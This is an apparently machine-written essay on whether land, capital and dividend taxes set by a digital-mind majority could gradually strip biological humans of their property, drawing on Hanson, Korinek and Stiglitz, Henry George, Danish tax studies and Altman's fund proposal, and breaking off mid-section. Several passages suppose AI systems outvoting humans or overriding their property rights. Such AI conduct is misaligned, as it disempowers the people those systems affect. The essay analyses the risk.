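# How Taxes on Land, Resources and Wealth Could Gradually Expropriate Biological Humans

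## Why taxes matter to humans who live on what they own

Expropriation by taxation is the loss of most of a group's property through taxes that are lawful in form. A legislature sets a rate, an assessor sends a bill, and an owner who cannot pay it sells, borrows or forfeits. Governments have used taxes this way against particular groups. The question here is whether the same could happen to biological humans, meaning people living in organic bodies, in a future society where digital minds do most of the work and cast most of the votes. Digital minds are AI systems or emulated brains that can have interests and, in the scenarios that follow, property and votes. A society has a digital majority when digital minds outnumber biological humans and can outvote them.

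Hardly anyone has written about how a digital majority would tax, apart from a short forum exchange about AIs that might tax land or atoms. Economists have written much about what would happen to wages and land prices once machines can do all the work, and there is a long record of how taxes affect people who own much and earn little. Claims about the digital majority are inferences from those two sources.

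A tax is a compulsory payment to a government, and the tax base is what it is charged on, such as land, income or energy use. Land rent is what a plot would earn in a year for its location and natural qualities alone, without buildings. Site value is the market price of the plot without its buildings. If a bare plot would bring in $5,000 a year for ever, and investors can get 5 per cent elsewhere, they will pay about $100,000 for it, since 5 per cent of $100,000 is $5,000. Expected future demand can push the price up for years while the family living on the plot receives no income from it, and a tax on site value rises with the price.

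### Hanson's retired humans

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), gives the most concrete picture of humans living entirely on their assets. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain, built from a scan, that behaves as the original person would. Ems are easy to copy, so an employer can train one and run a million. Competition among the copies drives wages down to no more than about four times the cost of renting the hardware. A typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, the economy doubles every few weeks, and the era may last only a year or two of calendar time.

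A wage that pays for a slice of a computer is too low to feed a human body, so all humans retire. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson described humans as collectively rich and getting richer fast. But he said in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that most people would need stocks, bonds, real estate or patents to survive, and that people without them "may or may not get charity". Taxes on property threaten only people who own some, and a large group might own none. The economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel report in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and that 42 per cent owned no stock in 2022.

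Hanson suggests that ems might leave retired humans their property for the same reasons that workers today do not kill pensioners and take their savings. Workers hold back partly because killing and robbing pensioners would shake the legal and financial institutions on which everyone relies, and partly because they have personal ties to them. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes this argument in his review of the book at Econlib (2016).

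Caplan objects that ems live through millennia in a single human year, so even if each em generation has only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over one human year is around 40 per cent. (A hundred generations give 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 per cent.) This assumes that each generation carries the same independent risk, which is doubtful, since institutions that have lasted fifty generations may well be more stable than new ones. Hanson did not contest the arithmetic. He replied in a follow-up exchange at Econlib (2016) that the book offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees, and that he could say little in it about what comes after the em era.

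Both economists have open seizure in mind, not taxation. Hanson's main safeguard is that seizing human property would endanger institutions that ems need too. A tax that a legislature passes in the ordinary way leaves the courts, registries and banks intact, so the safeguard seems weaker against it. It still offers some protection, because ems also retire in Hanson's scenario, and any em who lives on savings would have to pay a general tax on savings and would have a reason to vote against it.

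### The argument in four premises

The case that taxes could strip biological humans of their property needs four things to be true at once:

1. Biological humans own inputs, such as land, energy and capital, for which digital minds or their employers would pay.
2. They have little income except from those holdings.
3. Others set the tax rates.
4. The revenue need not return to them.

Together these describe an owner who gets a bill every year, cannot earn the money to pay it, cannot vote it down and gets none of the revenue. Even if nobody wishes humans harm, once the bill exceeds what the holdings bring in, the owner has to sell some of them and has less to pay the next bill with. The buyers are those with income, who in a digital economy are mostly digital minds and the firms that run them.

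The conclusion weakens if any one of the premises fails. If nobody wants the land that humans hold, its site value stays low and a tax proportional to it takes little. If humans still earn wages, or draw a pension that rises with the economy, they can pay the tax out of income and keep their homes, as most homeowners do now.

It is harder to judge who would control the tax rates. Caplan thinks that humans in Hanson's scenario would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", much as shareholders are in charge of a firm whose workers outnumber them. This follows if political power goes with ownership, but it would not go with ownership if digital minds held most of the votes. A large digital population need not hold most of the votes, however. A commenter in the forum thread *Ideas wanted* pointed out that giving every copy a vote would put a heavy artificial restriction on making legal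 copies. Hanson also thinks that "one em one vote works badly", and considers votes weighted by speed feasible, though they would require intrusive monitoring. If weight rose in proportion to speed, a typical em's vote would count as much as those of about a thousand humans. If the law gave copies no vote, humans might continue to set the rates even in a population with billions of digital minds.

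Suppose the government pays out all the revenue as an equal dividend per head. If humans own a share *s* of the tax base and make up a share *p* of the recipients, then out of total revenue *T* they pay *sT* and get back *pT*, for a net loss of (*s* − *p*)*T*. In an invented example, humans with 60 per cent of the land and 1 per cent of the population would pay $60 of every $100 in land tax and receive $1. With 2 per cent of the land and 10 per cent of the population, they would pay $2 and receive $10. An equal dividend therefore doesn't by itself protect a small minority that owns a lot, though it could be the best protection available to a minority that owns little.

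### A smaller share, a forced move, a real loss

People who worry about human property in a digital economy often run together three outcomes that differ a great deal for the person concerned.

In Hanson's scenario, the human fraction of wealth falls while total human wealth rises fast. If humans own all of an economy worth 100, and it grows to 10,000 of which they own 1,000, their share falls from 100 to 10 per cent but they are ten times richer. This relative loss can happen without any tax. Trammell and Patel expect that in an automated economy, whoever saves most and invests best will grow richer faster than everybody else, and digital minds that spend little on themselves could do both. A relative loss may still matter politically, since wealth buys influence over the next tax law.

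Displacement means that an owner is paid to give up a place because someone else will pay more for it. CRE Daily's *Data Center Site Demand Fuels Surging US Land Prices* describes a 44-acre site in Northern Virginia that sold for $39.5 million in 2021 and later went to Amazon for $120 million. Only owners are paid when they are priced out. Industrial firms that had hoped to build in the area are moving to cheaper markets further out and get no compensation, just as tenants get none when their landlord raises the rent.

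Absolute loss leaves people with less than they started with, measured by what it will buy. Expropriation by taxation is absolute loss on a large scale, with a tax as the cause. Displacement can turn into it. TechSpot's *This Kentucky family rejected a $26 million data center offer* (2026) reports on farmers who turned down a buyer described as a major AI company. They could refuse because keeping the farm cost them no more after the offer than before. If an assessor took the offer as the land's site value, a yearly tax of 1 per cent would come to $260,000, and the family would have to find that sum again every year it went on refusing. (Such a tax would also lower the price that buyers offer, so the bill would be somewhat smaller.)

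### Do humans own what a digital economy needs?

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) makes the economic case for the first premise. In its model, output is Y = F(K, H + M), where K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Because H and M are added together, a machine can replace a worker perfectly. Each input earns what its last unit adds to output. An extra machine is therefore paid all of the output it adds, so the changes in everyone else's income must cancel out. Wages fall because labour is less scarce, and the total return to capital rises by the amount that existing labour, human and machine, loses.

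Over a longer period, investors build more capital, its return drops again, and wages may recover, but nobody can build more land. If production depends on land or some other input that people cannot reproduce, that input eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and its owners collect all the rents. Korinek and Stiglitz call this the return of scarcity. In a more speculative part of the paper, they imagine AI systems that act on their own account and multiply, using up energy and materials. Competition among these systems pushes up the price of land and energy until ordinary humans can no longer afford enough of either.

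Humans start out owning some of these scarce inputs, and Korinek and Stiglitz suggest forbidding them to transfer what they own. Owners could then keep using their land and energy whatever the market price, in a kind of human "reservation". Without a ban they would be tempted to sell, because humans may be less patient than AI systems and because AI systems may earn more from the same inputs and so bid higher. The paper assumes in a footnote that the AI systems do not use their powers to abrogate these property rights. But a ban on sales would not protect humans from a yearly tax, and an owner who must pay the tax and may not sell is worse off than one who can sell. Korinek and Stiglitz's alternative, an income for humans that rises with the prices of land and energy, would work better because it would also give owners cash to pay the tax.

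Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxing the owners of scarce inputs, since a tax on something in fixed supply does not shrink the supply. They would use the money to compensate human workers whose wages have fallen. In Hanson's scenario, the workers living at bare subsistence are ems and the landlords are human. With ems as the workers, the same reasoning would support taxing humans instead of protecting them, though neither Hanson nor Korinek and Stiglitz draw that conclusion.

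Trammell and Patel give reasons to doubt that land owned by humans will matter so much, at least for a long while. They estimate that about 5 per cent of world income goes to natural resources, and they see few signs of a rise. They presume the share will approach 100 per cent if technology matures and solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but that may be far off. Since a landlord will abandon a plot once the tax exceeds what the plot can rent for, 5 per cent of income is also roughly the most that taxes on natural resources could raise. In a footnote, they concede that this maximum is much higher if urban land is included, because people pay to be near other people. If capital becomes perfectly mobile, they expect the maximum to fall back to around 5 per cent.

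Ordinary houses look even less attractive to a digital buyer. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house "almost uniquely ill-suited" to gain from automation, because most of its value lies in the building or in its closeness to other people. A buyer who wanted land could get more than 400 acres of Montana pasture for the price of a median American house. Hanson's ems also crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

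The disagreement is partly about timing and partly about how easily producers can replace land with machines. If this is difficult, land's share of income rises as machines multiply, as Korinek and Stiglitz show. Even if natural resources only keep their 5 per cent share, the income from them grows a hundredfold if the economy does. The low share is mainly evidence that a digital majority looking for revenue would have more reason to tax capital than land, because capital would provide most of the revenue. This is less reassuring for a person whose only asset is a plot of land that has become valuable.

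Data centres are the nearest thing to a digital economy bidding for land, so prices in 2026 offer a small test of such bidding. American farm real estate averages $4,500 an acre, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Farmland Values Climb to New Highs as Cash Rents Hold Near Records* (2026). *Where value is created in data center land* (Mauro, 2026), written for the valuation firm Altus Group, puts the median for data-centre land in Northern Virginia at $2.8 million an acre, more than 600 times as much. In markets with poor service the price can be as low as $28,000. *Quantity versus quality*, the brokerage Avison Young's count of its market, reports that data centres account for 3 per cent of American development land deals and 30 per cent of the money spent.

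Buyers are paying more for electricity than for the land itself. Mauro finds that the best predictor of price is the amount of power a utility has committed to a site, and that plots within half a mile of a high-voltage substation fetch about double. CoStar News' *Prices for land with power access jump 51%* (2026) attributes that figure, which covers key data-centre markets, to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. Buyers bid this much because tenants pay high rents. CBRE's *Fast-Growing North American Data Center Market Set Records in 2025* gives an average lease rate of $194.95 per kilowatt a month, or about $2.3 million a year for each megawatt. That is almost the price of an acre in Northern Virginia, though the landlord must also pay for the building.

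This supports the first premise for a few owners. Buyers who want land for machines can already outbid farmers and factories by enormous margins for particular plots, but the average price of farmland rose only 3.4 per cent in the year. The scarcity behind the highest prices is also partly man-made. A utility can build another substation elsewhere, and the owner of a plot near it then has the valuable land and owes whatever tax falls on its value.

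## How a land value tax transfers the value of land

A land value tax is a recurring tax on the value of a site, excluding buildings and other improvements. It can transfer most of a plot's value from the owner to the government while the owner keeps legal title. Henry George recommended it partly for that reason in *Progress and Poverty* (1879).

### Taking the rent and leaving the title

George believed that poverty persisted amid growing wealth because landowners collected the gains as rent. He held that private property in land was unjust, and that the government could fairly abolish all titles at once and rent the land to the highest bidders. But he thought this would upset people's habits and require many new officials, so he preferred a quieter method. Owners would keep their plots, with the right to sell or bequeath them, and hand over the rent as tax. "It is not necessary to confiscate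 land; it is only necessary to confiscate rent," he wrote. The government would abolish all other taxes and raise the land tax whenever rents rose. It would leave owners a small percentage of the rent, because George expected this to cost the public less than having officials rent out the land.

George openly argued that great changes are easiest to make under old forms, and added that successful founders of tyranny had understood this too. If a digital majority followed his plan, the land registry would show biological humans owning as many acres after the tax as before, and only the payments would show that the rent now went elsewhere. Pullen (2001), in *Henry George's Land Reform*, points out that George relied on a distinction between possessing land and owning it that he never formally defined. The distinction may matter little to someone who lives on the plot, but possession without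 the rent is worth very little to someone who lives on the income from it.

The plan is hardest on people who have just bought land. If a family paid $100,000 out of its wages for a plot, the seller received the earlier increases in value, and the tax takes what the family earned by working. George sets out this objection in his chapter *Claim of Land Owners to Compensation* and rejects it. He says the land was never the seller's to sell, and that the common law gives nothing to an innocent buyer whose title turns out to be bad. The common law takes the buildings too, whereas George would let owners keep them. He also regards every rent payment as a fresh robbery of the people who work, because rent comes out of each year's production. If the government compensated owners in full, it would have to tax labour and capital to pay them the same income in another form.

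The comparison with a bad title is weak. A court takes land from an innocent buyer because someone else already had a better legal claim, whereas George asks the government to take away the value of a title it has recorded and enforced. Harry Gunnison Brown, quoted on the website Wealth and Want, argues more modestly that people who buy land, like people who buy anything else, have no guarantee that public policy will never change. That is true, and a fair answer to an owner who complains about a small increase. But the same argument would justify a tax of any size on any asset, so it can't show that taking most of what somebody paid is fair.

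John Stuart Mill had proposed a compromise in which the government would value all land at its current market price and take only later increases. George thought this might be better than nothing. It would suit biological humans much better than George's plan, since they would keep what their land was worth before digital minds began bidding for it and lose only the gains from that bidding.

George also denied that most owners would be worse off. In *Of the Effect Upon Individuals and Classes*, another chapter of the book, he concedes that a homeowner's lot would in theory lose its entire selling value. But he argues that the lot would be as useful as before and any other lot would be just as cheap, while wages would rise and taxes on houses and goods would disappear. George limits this promise to people whose interests as landowners do not greatly exceed their interests as workers or capitalists.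 It would therefore exclude retired humans who own only land, though it might cover those who also own shares. A commenter in the forum thread *Why Georgism Lost Its Popularity* concedes that it is hard to prove that lower taxes elsewhere compensate the same people who lose their land value.

### How far the price falls

Suppose a plot will earn a rent R every year, investors can get a return r elsewhere, and the government charges a yearly tax t on the site value. Buyers will pay the price P at which the rent left after tax gives them the same return as other investments:

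R − tP = rP, and therefore P = R/(r + t).

Without the tax the price would be R/r, so whoever owns the plot when the government announces the tax loses the fraction t/(r + t) of its value. Economists call this capitalisation, because the price drops at once by the value of all the future tax payments. The table below shows the results for a plot that earns $5,000 a year when investors can earn 5 per cent elsewhere. The last column is for a plot whose rent grows by 3 per cent a year.

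| Yearly tax on site value | Price of the plot | Yearly tax bill | Value lost, constant rent | Value lost, growing rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | $83,333 | $833 | 17% | 33% |
| 2.5% | $66,667 | $1,667 | 33% | 56% |
| 5% | $50,000 | $2,500 | 50% | 71% |
| 20% | $20,000 | $4,000 | 80% | 91% |

The government's share of each year's rent equals the fraction of the land's value that the owner loses. With a 20 per cent tax, the government collects $4,000 of the $5,000 rent, as if it owned four fifths of the plot. No tax rate can collect all of the rent, because the plot's price falls as the rate rises. To collect 99 per cent of the rent in this example, the government would have to charge 495 per cent of the plot's price every year.

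When rent grows at a yearly rate g, the owner also gains gP a year from the rising price. Adding this gain to the equation gives P = R/(r + t − g), and the fraction lost becomes t/(r + t − g), as long as g is smaller than r. Growth makes the loss larger because buyers pay for higher future rents, so the price and the tax on it are high compared with this year's rent. For a given tax rate, the fraction lost depends on the gap between r and g. Investors in a very fast-growing digital economy would presumably also demand a much higher return, so the gap could widen or narrow.

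An owner who loses a larger fraction of the land's value can still have a valuable asset. If the rent grows by 3 per cent a year, the plot is worth $250,000 without a tax and about $111,000 with a tax of 2.5 per cent. If nobody raises the tax rate, the taxed plot's value grows with the rent and reaches $250,000 after about 27 years.

Later buyers lose nothing, because the lower price offsets the tax. Someone who buys the constant-rent plot after a 2.5 per cent tax takes effect pays the government $1,667 a year but saves $33,333 on the price, which yields the same $1,667 a year at 5 per cent. The entire loss falls on whoever owned the plot when the tax was announced, even if they never sell. This makes the tax hard to undo fairly. If a later legislature repealed it, the price would return to $100,000 and the gain would go to whoever owned the plot by then. Human families who had sold to digital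 firms in the meantime would get nothing back.

Announcing the tax in advance reduces the loss, but the loss still falls on whoever owns the land when the announcement is made. If the government announces today that a 2.5 per cent tax will start in ten years, the constant-rent plot immediately loses about 20 per cent of its value. Each unannounced increase imposes a further loss on whoever owns the land at the time.

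A tax on the plot's current price can't exceed the rent, because the price falls as the tax rate rises. A tax on an outdated or inflated value can. In the example, 20 per cent of the old price of $100,000 is $20,000 a year, four times the rent. Nobody would take the plot on those terms, even for free, and the owner would do best to abandon it if the law allows. The government would then collect nothing, so it has a reason to keep the tax below this level unless it wants the land itself.

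### Did Danish house prices fall?

Danish municipalities have had to tax the value of land since 1926. In 2007 the government cut their number from 270 to 98, mostly by merging them, and each merged municipality had to replace several tax rates with one. This raised the tax for some owners and lowered it for others, for reasons that had little to do with local house prices, so economists could use the reform to test whether the tax is capitalised into property prices.

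*Land Taxes and Housing Prices* (Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou, 2017) examined 211,209 sales of single-family houses in 250 areas between 2001 and 2008. The tax rate on land value rose by an average of 0.34 percentage points in 139 areas and fell by an average of 0.26 points in 105. In 2003, before the government announced the reform, average house prices in the two groups differed by only 2,000 kroner. By 2007, the average house was 78,000 kroner cheaper in the areas where the tax rose than in those where it fell.

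They then controlled for the official valuation of each house and for changes in local income tax, which stood in for changes in public services. They estimated that in 2007 an extra land tax equal to 0.1 per cent of a house's value lowered its price by 4.26 per cent. A fall of that size is consistent with buyers counting every future payment and discounting it at 2.3 per cent a year, close to the real interest rates that Danish households faced. Høj and colleagues concluded that buyers had capitalised the tax in full.

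Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, studied the same reform and found no effect on prices. They compared repeated sales of the same homes from 1995 to 2019 in neighbouring places that had merged. They predicted each place's tax change from its tax rate and population in 1995, so that a local boom just before the reform could not distort the result. They also used the fact that a land tax takes a larger share of a home's value when most of that value is in the land. Their estimate is precise enough to rule out full capitalisation at any discount rate below 8 per cent, and the usual estimates for housing are far lower than that.

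Nielsson and colleagues reproduced the price fall when they used a method closer to that of Høj and colleagues, and they traced it to holiday homes. The tax changes happened to be correlated with the number of holiday homes in an area, and prices in areas with many of them were already diverging from prices elsewhere. The effect disappeared once the researchers excluded holiday homes and controlled for the local share of such homes. This explanation is specific, and the later study has the stronger design, so the Danish evidence now counts against full capitalisation.

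It's less clear why prices didn't change. Nielsson and colleagues suggest that Danish rent controls let landlords add the tax to tenants' rent. But they also found no effect among single-family houses, most of which are owner-occupied. Perhaps buyers largely ignored tax-rate changes of about a third of a percentage point.

Buyers could not ignore a very large tax. If a 20 per cent tax left the price of the example plot at $100,000, the buyer would be paying $20,000 a year to receive $5,000. The formula may therefore be roughly right for taxes heavy enough to expropriate anyone, even if it fails for small tax changes. To the extent that capitalisation fails, tenants and later buyers bear part of the tax. In a digital society, these tenants and buyers would include younger humans who had inherited no land.

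### Altman's plan for the revenue

Landowners may lose nothing overall if the government refunds the tax to them. In the model that Nielsson and colleagues use, a full refund to landowners changes only the price of land. If the government keeps the money or spends it on things the owners don't value, the owners are poorer, so they consume less and work more. They also want less land, which pushes its price down further. Humans whom no one will hire at a living wage could not respond by working more.

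Sam Altman (2021), in *Moore's Law for Everything*, proposed returning the revenue to citizens. Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, expected software to do more and more of the work that people do, and wanted to tax companies and land, which he thought would hold most of the value. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in dollars. Both payments would go into an American Equity Fund, which would pay out each year to every citizen over 18. Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, assumed that both would roughly double in ten years, and calculated a payment of about $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults.

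The land tax in this plan has a precedent in Denmark, where owners paid between about 1.6 and 3.4 per cent of assessed land value before the country's reform. The tax on companies would dilute existing shareholdings. Each firm would issue new shares worth 2.5 per cent of its stock every year, so a holding of 1 per cent would shrink to half a per cent in 28 years. The holding would still gain value if the firm grew faster than it issued shares, and Altman wanted the tax to stay well below companies' average growth. He also proposed a constitutional amendment to fix the permitted rates, because voters might otherwise keep raising their own payments. The full rates would apply only after GDP had grown by half.

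Altman's amendment would limit how much a majority could take from owners, but not the number of recipients who could share the proceeds. OpenAI returned to the idea in an April 2026 policy paper, which proposes a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a share, according to To Vima. The paper does not specify a corporate tax rate (Fortune, 2026). Under both plans, the result for biological humans depends on who becomes a citizen.

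### Copying the recipients

If a world government collected all land rent and paid it out in equal shares, the 8 billion humans alive today would receive all of it. If 8 billion digital minds also received shares, humans would receive half. With 8 trillion digital minds, humans would receive about 0.1 per cent.

A tiny share of a much larger total might be enough to live on. Suppose rents come to $8 trillion a year, or $1,000 for each human. If 8 trillion digital minds receive equal shares and raise total rent a thousandfold, each human still gets about $1,000, but only about $100 if they raise it a hundredfold. The dividend falls whenever a new recipient adds less to total rent than the current dividend.

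The dividend itself would be a reason to create more recipients. If a copy qualifies for $1,000 a year and costs $100 to run, anyone who can claim its dividend makes $900 a year by creating it. Copying would remain profitable until the dividend fell to $100. Like wages in Hanson's scenario, the dividend would fall to roughly the cost of running the cheapest mind that qualifies, which is unlikely to be enough to feed a human.

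Altman's age limit would hardly slow this down. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human lives through 18 years in less than a week, and the law might count a copy of an adult as an adult from the start. George offers no reason to exclude digital minds either. He says that rent belongs to the whole community because the whole community creates it, and in a digital economy most of the demand for land could come from digital minds. Readers who commented on Altman's earlier essay *American Equity*, which proposed paying every adult citizen a share of GDP, raised immigration, a human version of the same problem.

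Rules about who receives the revenue could prevent the dilution. The simplest would pay only biological humans, though this would be hard to defend to digital minds who helped create the rent. A less exclusive rule would reserve a fixed percentage of the revenue for humans, such as half, however many digital minds there were.

The law could also make copies divide the original's share. A person copied 999 times would then have one share to split a thousand ways, and nobody else would lose anything. This works well for emulated brains, but AI systems that don't descend from any human are harder to cover, because a company could train many slightly different systems and claim a share for each. A rule that whoever creates a mind must first pay for its share would prevent this. When a firm sells new shares at full price, existing holders similarly own a smaller fraction of a firm that is worth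 correspondingly more. Children would presumably be exempt, so human births would still dilute the dividend, but far more slowly than copying would.

All of these rules give some newly created minds less than an existing person gets. A majority of digital minds could repeal the rules by an ordinary vote unless a constitution protected them, as Altman wanted for the tax rates he proposed.

### Land value taxes in 2026

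*Does Georgism Work?* (Doucet, 2026) reports more legislative progress on land value taxes than in decades. Lars Doucet works for the Center for Land Economics, which campaigns for the tax. In April 2026, Virginia and Kentucky passed laws that let municipalities tax land at a higher rate than buildings. The German state of Baden-Württemberg introduced a land value tax in 2025 that survived a court challenge, though Doucet calls its effective rate quite low. Supporters of the tax now lead the governments of Britain and South Korea. Doucet adds that many people expect AI to strengthen the case for the tax, as people who have grown rich from AI bid up land prices in San Francisco and Seoul.

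These changes are modest compared with George's plan. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Land Value Taxes*, a November 2026 brief from the American tax research institute ITEP, lists Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Virginia as the only states that let certain municipalities tax land and buildings at different rates. It explains that much of the recent interest is in encouraging denser building on underused land, not in raising revenue.

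Five years ago Doucet thought that campaigners for a land value tax had to win over the public and the experts before they turned to implementation. He now believes that the tedious work of implementation comes first and helps to create the consensus, and that winning arguments online is overrated. If he is right, a land tax could be in place before most owners have thought about how far its rate might rise. His 2021 essay relied on the study by Høj and colleagues to argue that landlords cannot pass the tax on, but the work of Nielsson and colleagues has since weakened that support.

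New Zealand has come closest to the combination that Altman proposed. The Opportunity Party campaigned there for a land value tax that would pay for a basic income for citizens. Hoskins (2026), in *Opportunity for Land Value Tax in New Zealand*, reports that the party won about 6 per cent of the vote on 7 November 2026, enough for 7 of 131 seats on preliminary results. The country first tried a land tax in 1878, the year before George published his book. The government that introduced it fell a year later, and its successors soon replaced it with a general property tax.

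## Why efficiency arguments favour taxing what cannot move

Many economists who reject George's view of property still support a land tax because it is hard for landowners to avoid and so distorts people's decisions very little. The same reasoning applies to anything whose owner cannot easily respond to a tax, which in a digital economy could include human bodies as well as human-owned land.

### Ramsey's rule

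The economist A. C. Pigou asked the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey which tax rates on goods would raise a fixed sum with the least harm to buyers. *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* (Stiglitz, 2014) credits Ramsey's 1927 answer with giving rise to the modern theory of optimal taxation. Ramsey ruled out lump-sum taxes, which people owe whatever they do, so every tax in his problem discourages people from buying something.

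The answer depends on elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when its price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose the government raises the tax on a good until its price goes up by one cent. People who buy *x* units pay *x* cents more. The government gains less than that, because people buy fewer units and it loses the tax on the units they no longer buy. If the tax is a share θ of the price paid, and the elasticity of demand is ε, the government loses θε*x* cents in this way. Each extra dollar of revenue therefore costs buyers

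1/(1 − θε) dollars.

If this cost is higher for one good than for another, the government can reduce the harm by taxing the costlier good less and the other more. It can do no better once the cost is the same for every good, which means that θε must equal the same constant *k* for all of them. The tax on each good is then

θ = k/ε.

The inverse-elasticity rule sets the tax on each good, as a share of the price paid, at a constant *k* divided by the good's elasticity of demand. The constant is larger when the government needs more revenue. If *k* is 0.05, a good with an elasticity of 0.2 is taxed at 25 per cent and a good with an elasticity of 2 at 2.5 per cent. Sales of both goods fall by roughly 5 per cent, in line with Ramsey's more general result that the best taxes reduce consumption of every good in the same proportion. The last dollar of revenue costs buyers about $1.05 whichever good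 it comes from. If the government taxed both goods at 10 per cent instead, the last dollar raised from the inelastic good would cost buyers about $1.02, and the last dollar raised from the elastic one would cost them $1.25.

The simple rule needs several assumptions:

- All buyers are identical, so it makes no difference who pays.
- The government cannot use lump-sum taxes.
- Demand for each good does not depend on the prices of the others.
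- Producers can supply any amount at the same cost, so they earn no rent and buyers bear the whole tax.
- Markets are competitive, and no good causes harm, such as pollution, that a tax should correct.

The supply of land is fixed, which violates the fourth assumption, but Ramsey's formula covers this case. Prosper Australia, a Georgist group, points out that Ramsey made the tax proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the supply and demand elasticities, although economists usually remember only the demand part. As the elasticity of supply approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit. Ramsey concluded that if the supply of or demand for a commodity is absolutely inelastic, "the whole of the revenue should be collected off it". Gaffney (2008), in *A.C. Pigou on Supply, Demand, and Taxation*, quotes a 1928 passage in which Pigou wrote that the tax on every other commodity must then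 be nil.

### Capital that can leave

A country's tax revenue depends on how much of the tax base stays within its borders, so the country can lose revenue when what it taxes moves abroad, even if the world has as much of it as before. A digital mind could presumably move by sending its files to a data centre in another country, and an investor can build the next factory abroad. Humans can emigrate too, but they do so slowly and cannot take their land.

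Trammell and Patel argue that investors move capital to avoid a tax much faster than workers emigrate to avoid one, because people care more about where they live than about where their capital is. They think this is probably the main reason governments tax capital income at much lower rates than wages. The gap in rates is only indirect evidence of how mobile capital is, since it reflects governments' fears as well as investors' behaviour, and it doesn't measure how much capital would leave after a particular tax rise.

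They expect full automation to make capital still more mobile. Most equipment stays where it is, but it wears out within a decade or two and owners can replace it elsewhere. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests all the returns. One country then raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the capital as the high-tax country after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this happens within a year. Faster technical progress would also make old equipment obsolete sooner. Factories would no longer need to be near skilled workers, so robots could run them almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or outer space, where no country could tax them.

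Tax havens would also become harder to control. Today, a haven with few people has a small economy, so larger countries can sanction it at little cost to themselves. In an automated world, the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined and threaten anyone who tried to punish it. Trammell and Patel see some hope that AI could help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but they call this hope tenuous.

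Countries that compete for capital would have a reason to tax land instead, because land cannot leave, though land taxes alone might raise too little. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use this argument to support taxing both land and energy. They add that AI needs both and that meters already record electricity use. But they expect taxes on capital to reduce inequality more reliably if the revenue pays for a basic income, and they would prefer countries to cooperate so that moving capital abroad does not avoid the tax. They also mention a proposal to base firms' contributions to a public fund on their domestic sales, so that firms cannot avoid contributing by moving their machines.

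A digital majority would still be exposed to taxes on immobile things, because a digital mind may be able to leave in an instant but its data centre, land and power supply stay behind. A uniform tax on land would fall most heavily on humans only if they owned more of it than digital minds did. If a world government set the same tax rates everywhere, most capital could no longer avoid tax by moving, although land would still have the advantage of being in fixed supply.

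Korinek and Lockwood (2026) observe in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that governments currently tax rents from fixed factors, meaning inputs such as land that nobody can produce more of, much less than theory recommends. They attribute this to the difficulty of measuring rents and the politics of taxing them. Those politics presumably include landowners' votes, which would have less influence if most voters were digital minds who owned no land.

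### Taxing a kind of person

A trait that nobody can change is an even safer tax base than land, because its owner cannot sell it. In 1978 the economist George Akerlof used the word "tagging" for policies that depend on such traits, which he wanted to use to help the poor. Paying everyone who has a low income gives other people a reason to earn less, but a government that can identify a mostly poor group, such as people with a disability, can pay that group more without weakening anyone else's reason to work.

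Greg Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl applied the same logic to height in 2010. Taller people earn more on average, and nobody can become shorter to save tax. A government that wanted only to maximise total welfare would therefore tax a tall person more than a short person with the same income. Most people would reject such a tax. Either they are wrong, or total welfare leaves out something that matters in taxation. Korinek and Lockwood call the paper provocative and say it draws attention to how much less governments use tagging than standard theory would suggest.

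To illustrate the general point, Stiglitz supposes that all productive people eat chocolate ice cream and everyone else eats vanilla. A tax on chocolate ice cream might then usefully supplement the income tax. He also notes that governments can easily observe traits such as age and gender, and calls it an open question why they don't use them more.

The same calculation could justify a tax on being a biological human, though none of these economists suggests one. In Hanson's scenario, humans as a group are rich and ems live at subsistence, so having an organic body would be a good sign of wealth. Unlike a tax on wealth, a tax on having a body would not discourage saving. It would, however, hit humans without assets especially hard. A government concerned with total welfare would try to spare them by taxing poor humans at a lower rate, but if it could observe wealth well enough to do that,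 it would have less need to use bodies as a proxy. Korinek and Lockwood suggest in a footnote that advanced AI may give governments much better information about individuals, which would weaken the case for tags in general.

Having an organic body might not be a permanent trait either. If humans could become ems by having their brains scanned, a large enough tax on bodies would push people to do it. The tax would then change behaviour, and its victims might regard that change as worse than losing their property. Tagging could also work in humans' favour. If most humans became poor, having a body would be a reliable sign of need, and Akerlof's reasoning would support paying them more.

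### Two stages of an automated economy

Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments should raise money as machines take over the work. In the first of their two stages, few people earn wages but humans still consume most of what the economy produces. If capital earns a share α of output and the elasticity of labour supply is ε, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

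With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit falls from 50 per cent of output to less than 10 per cent as capital's share of output rises from a third to nine tenths.

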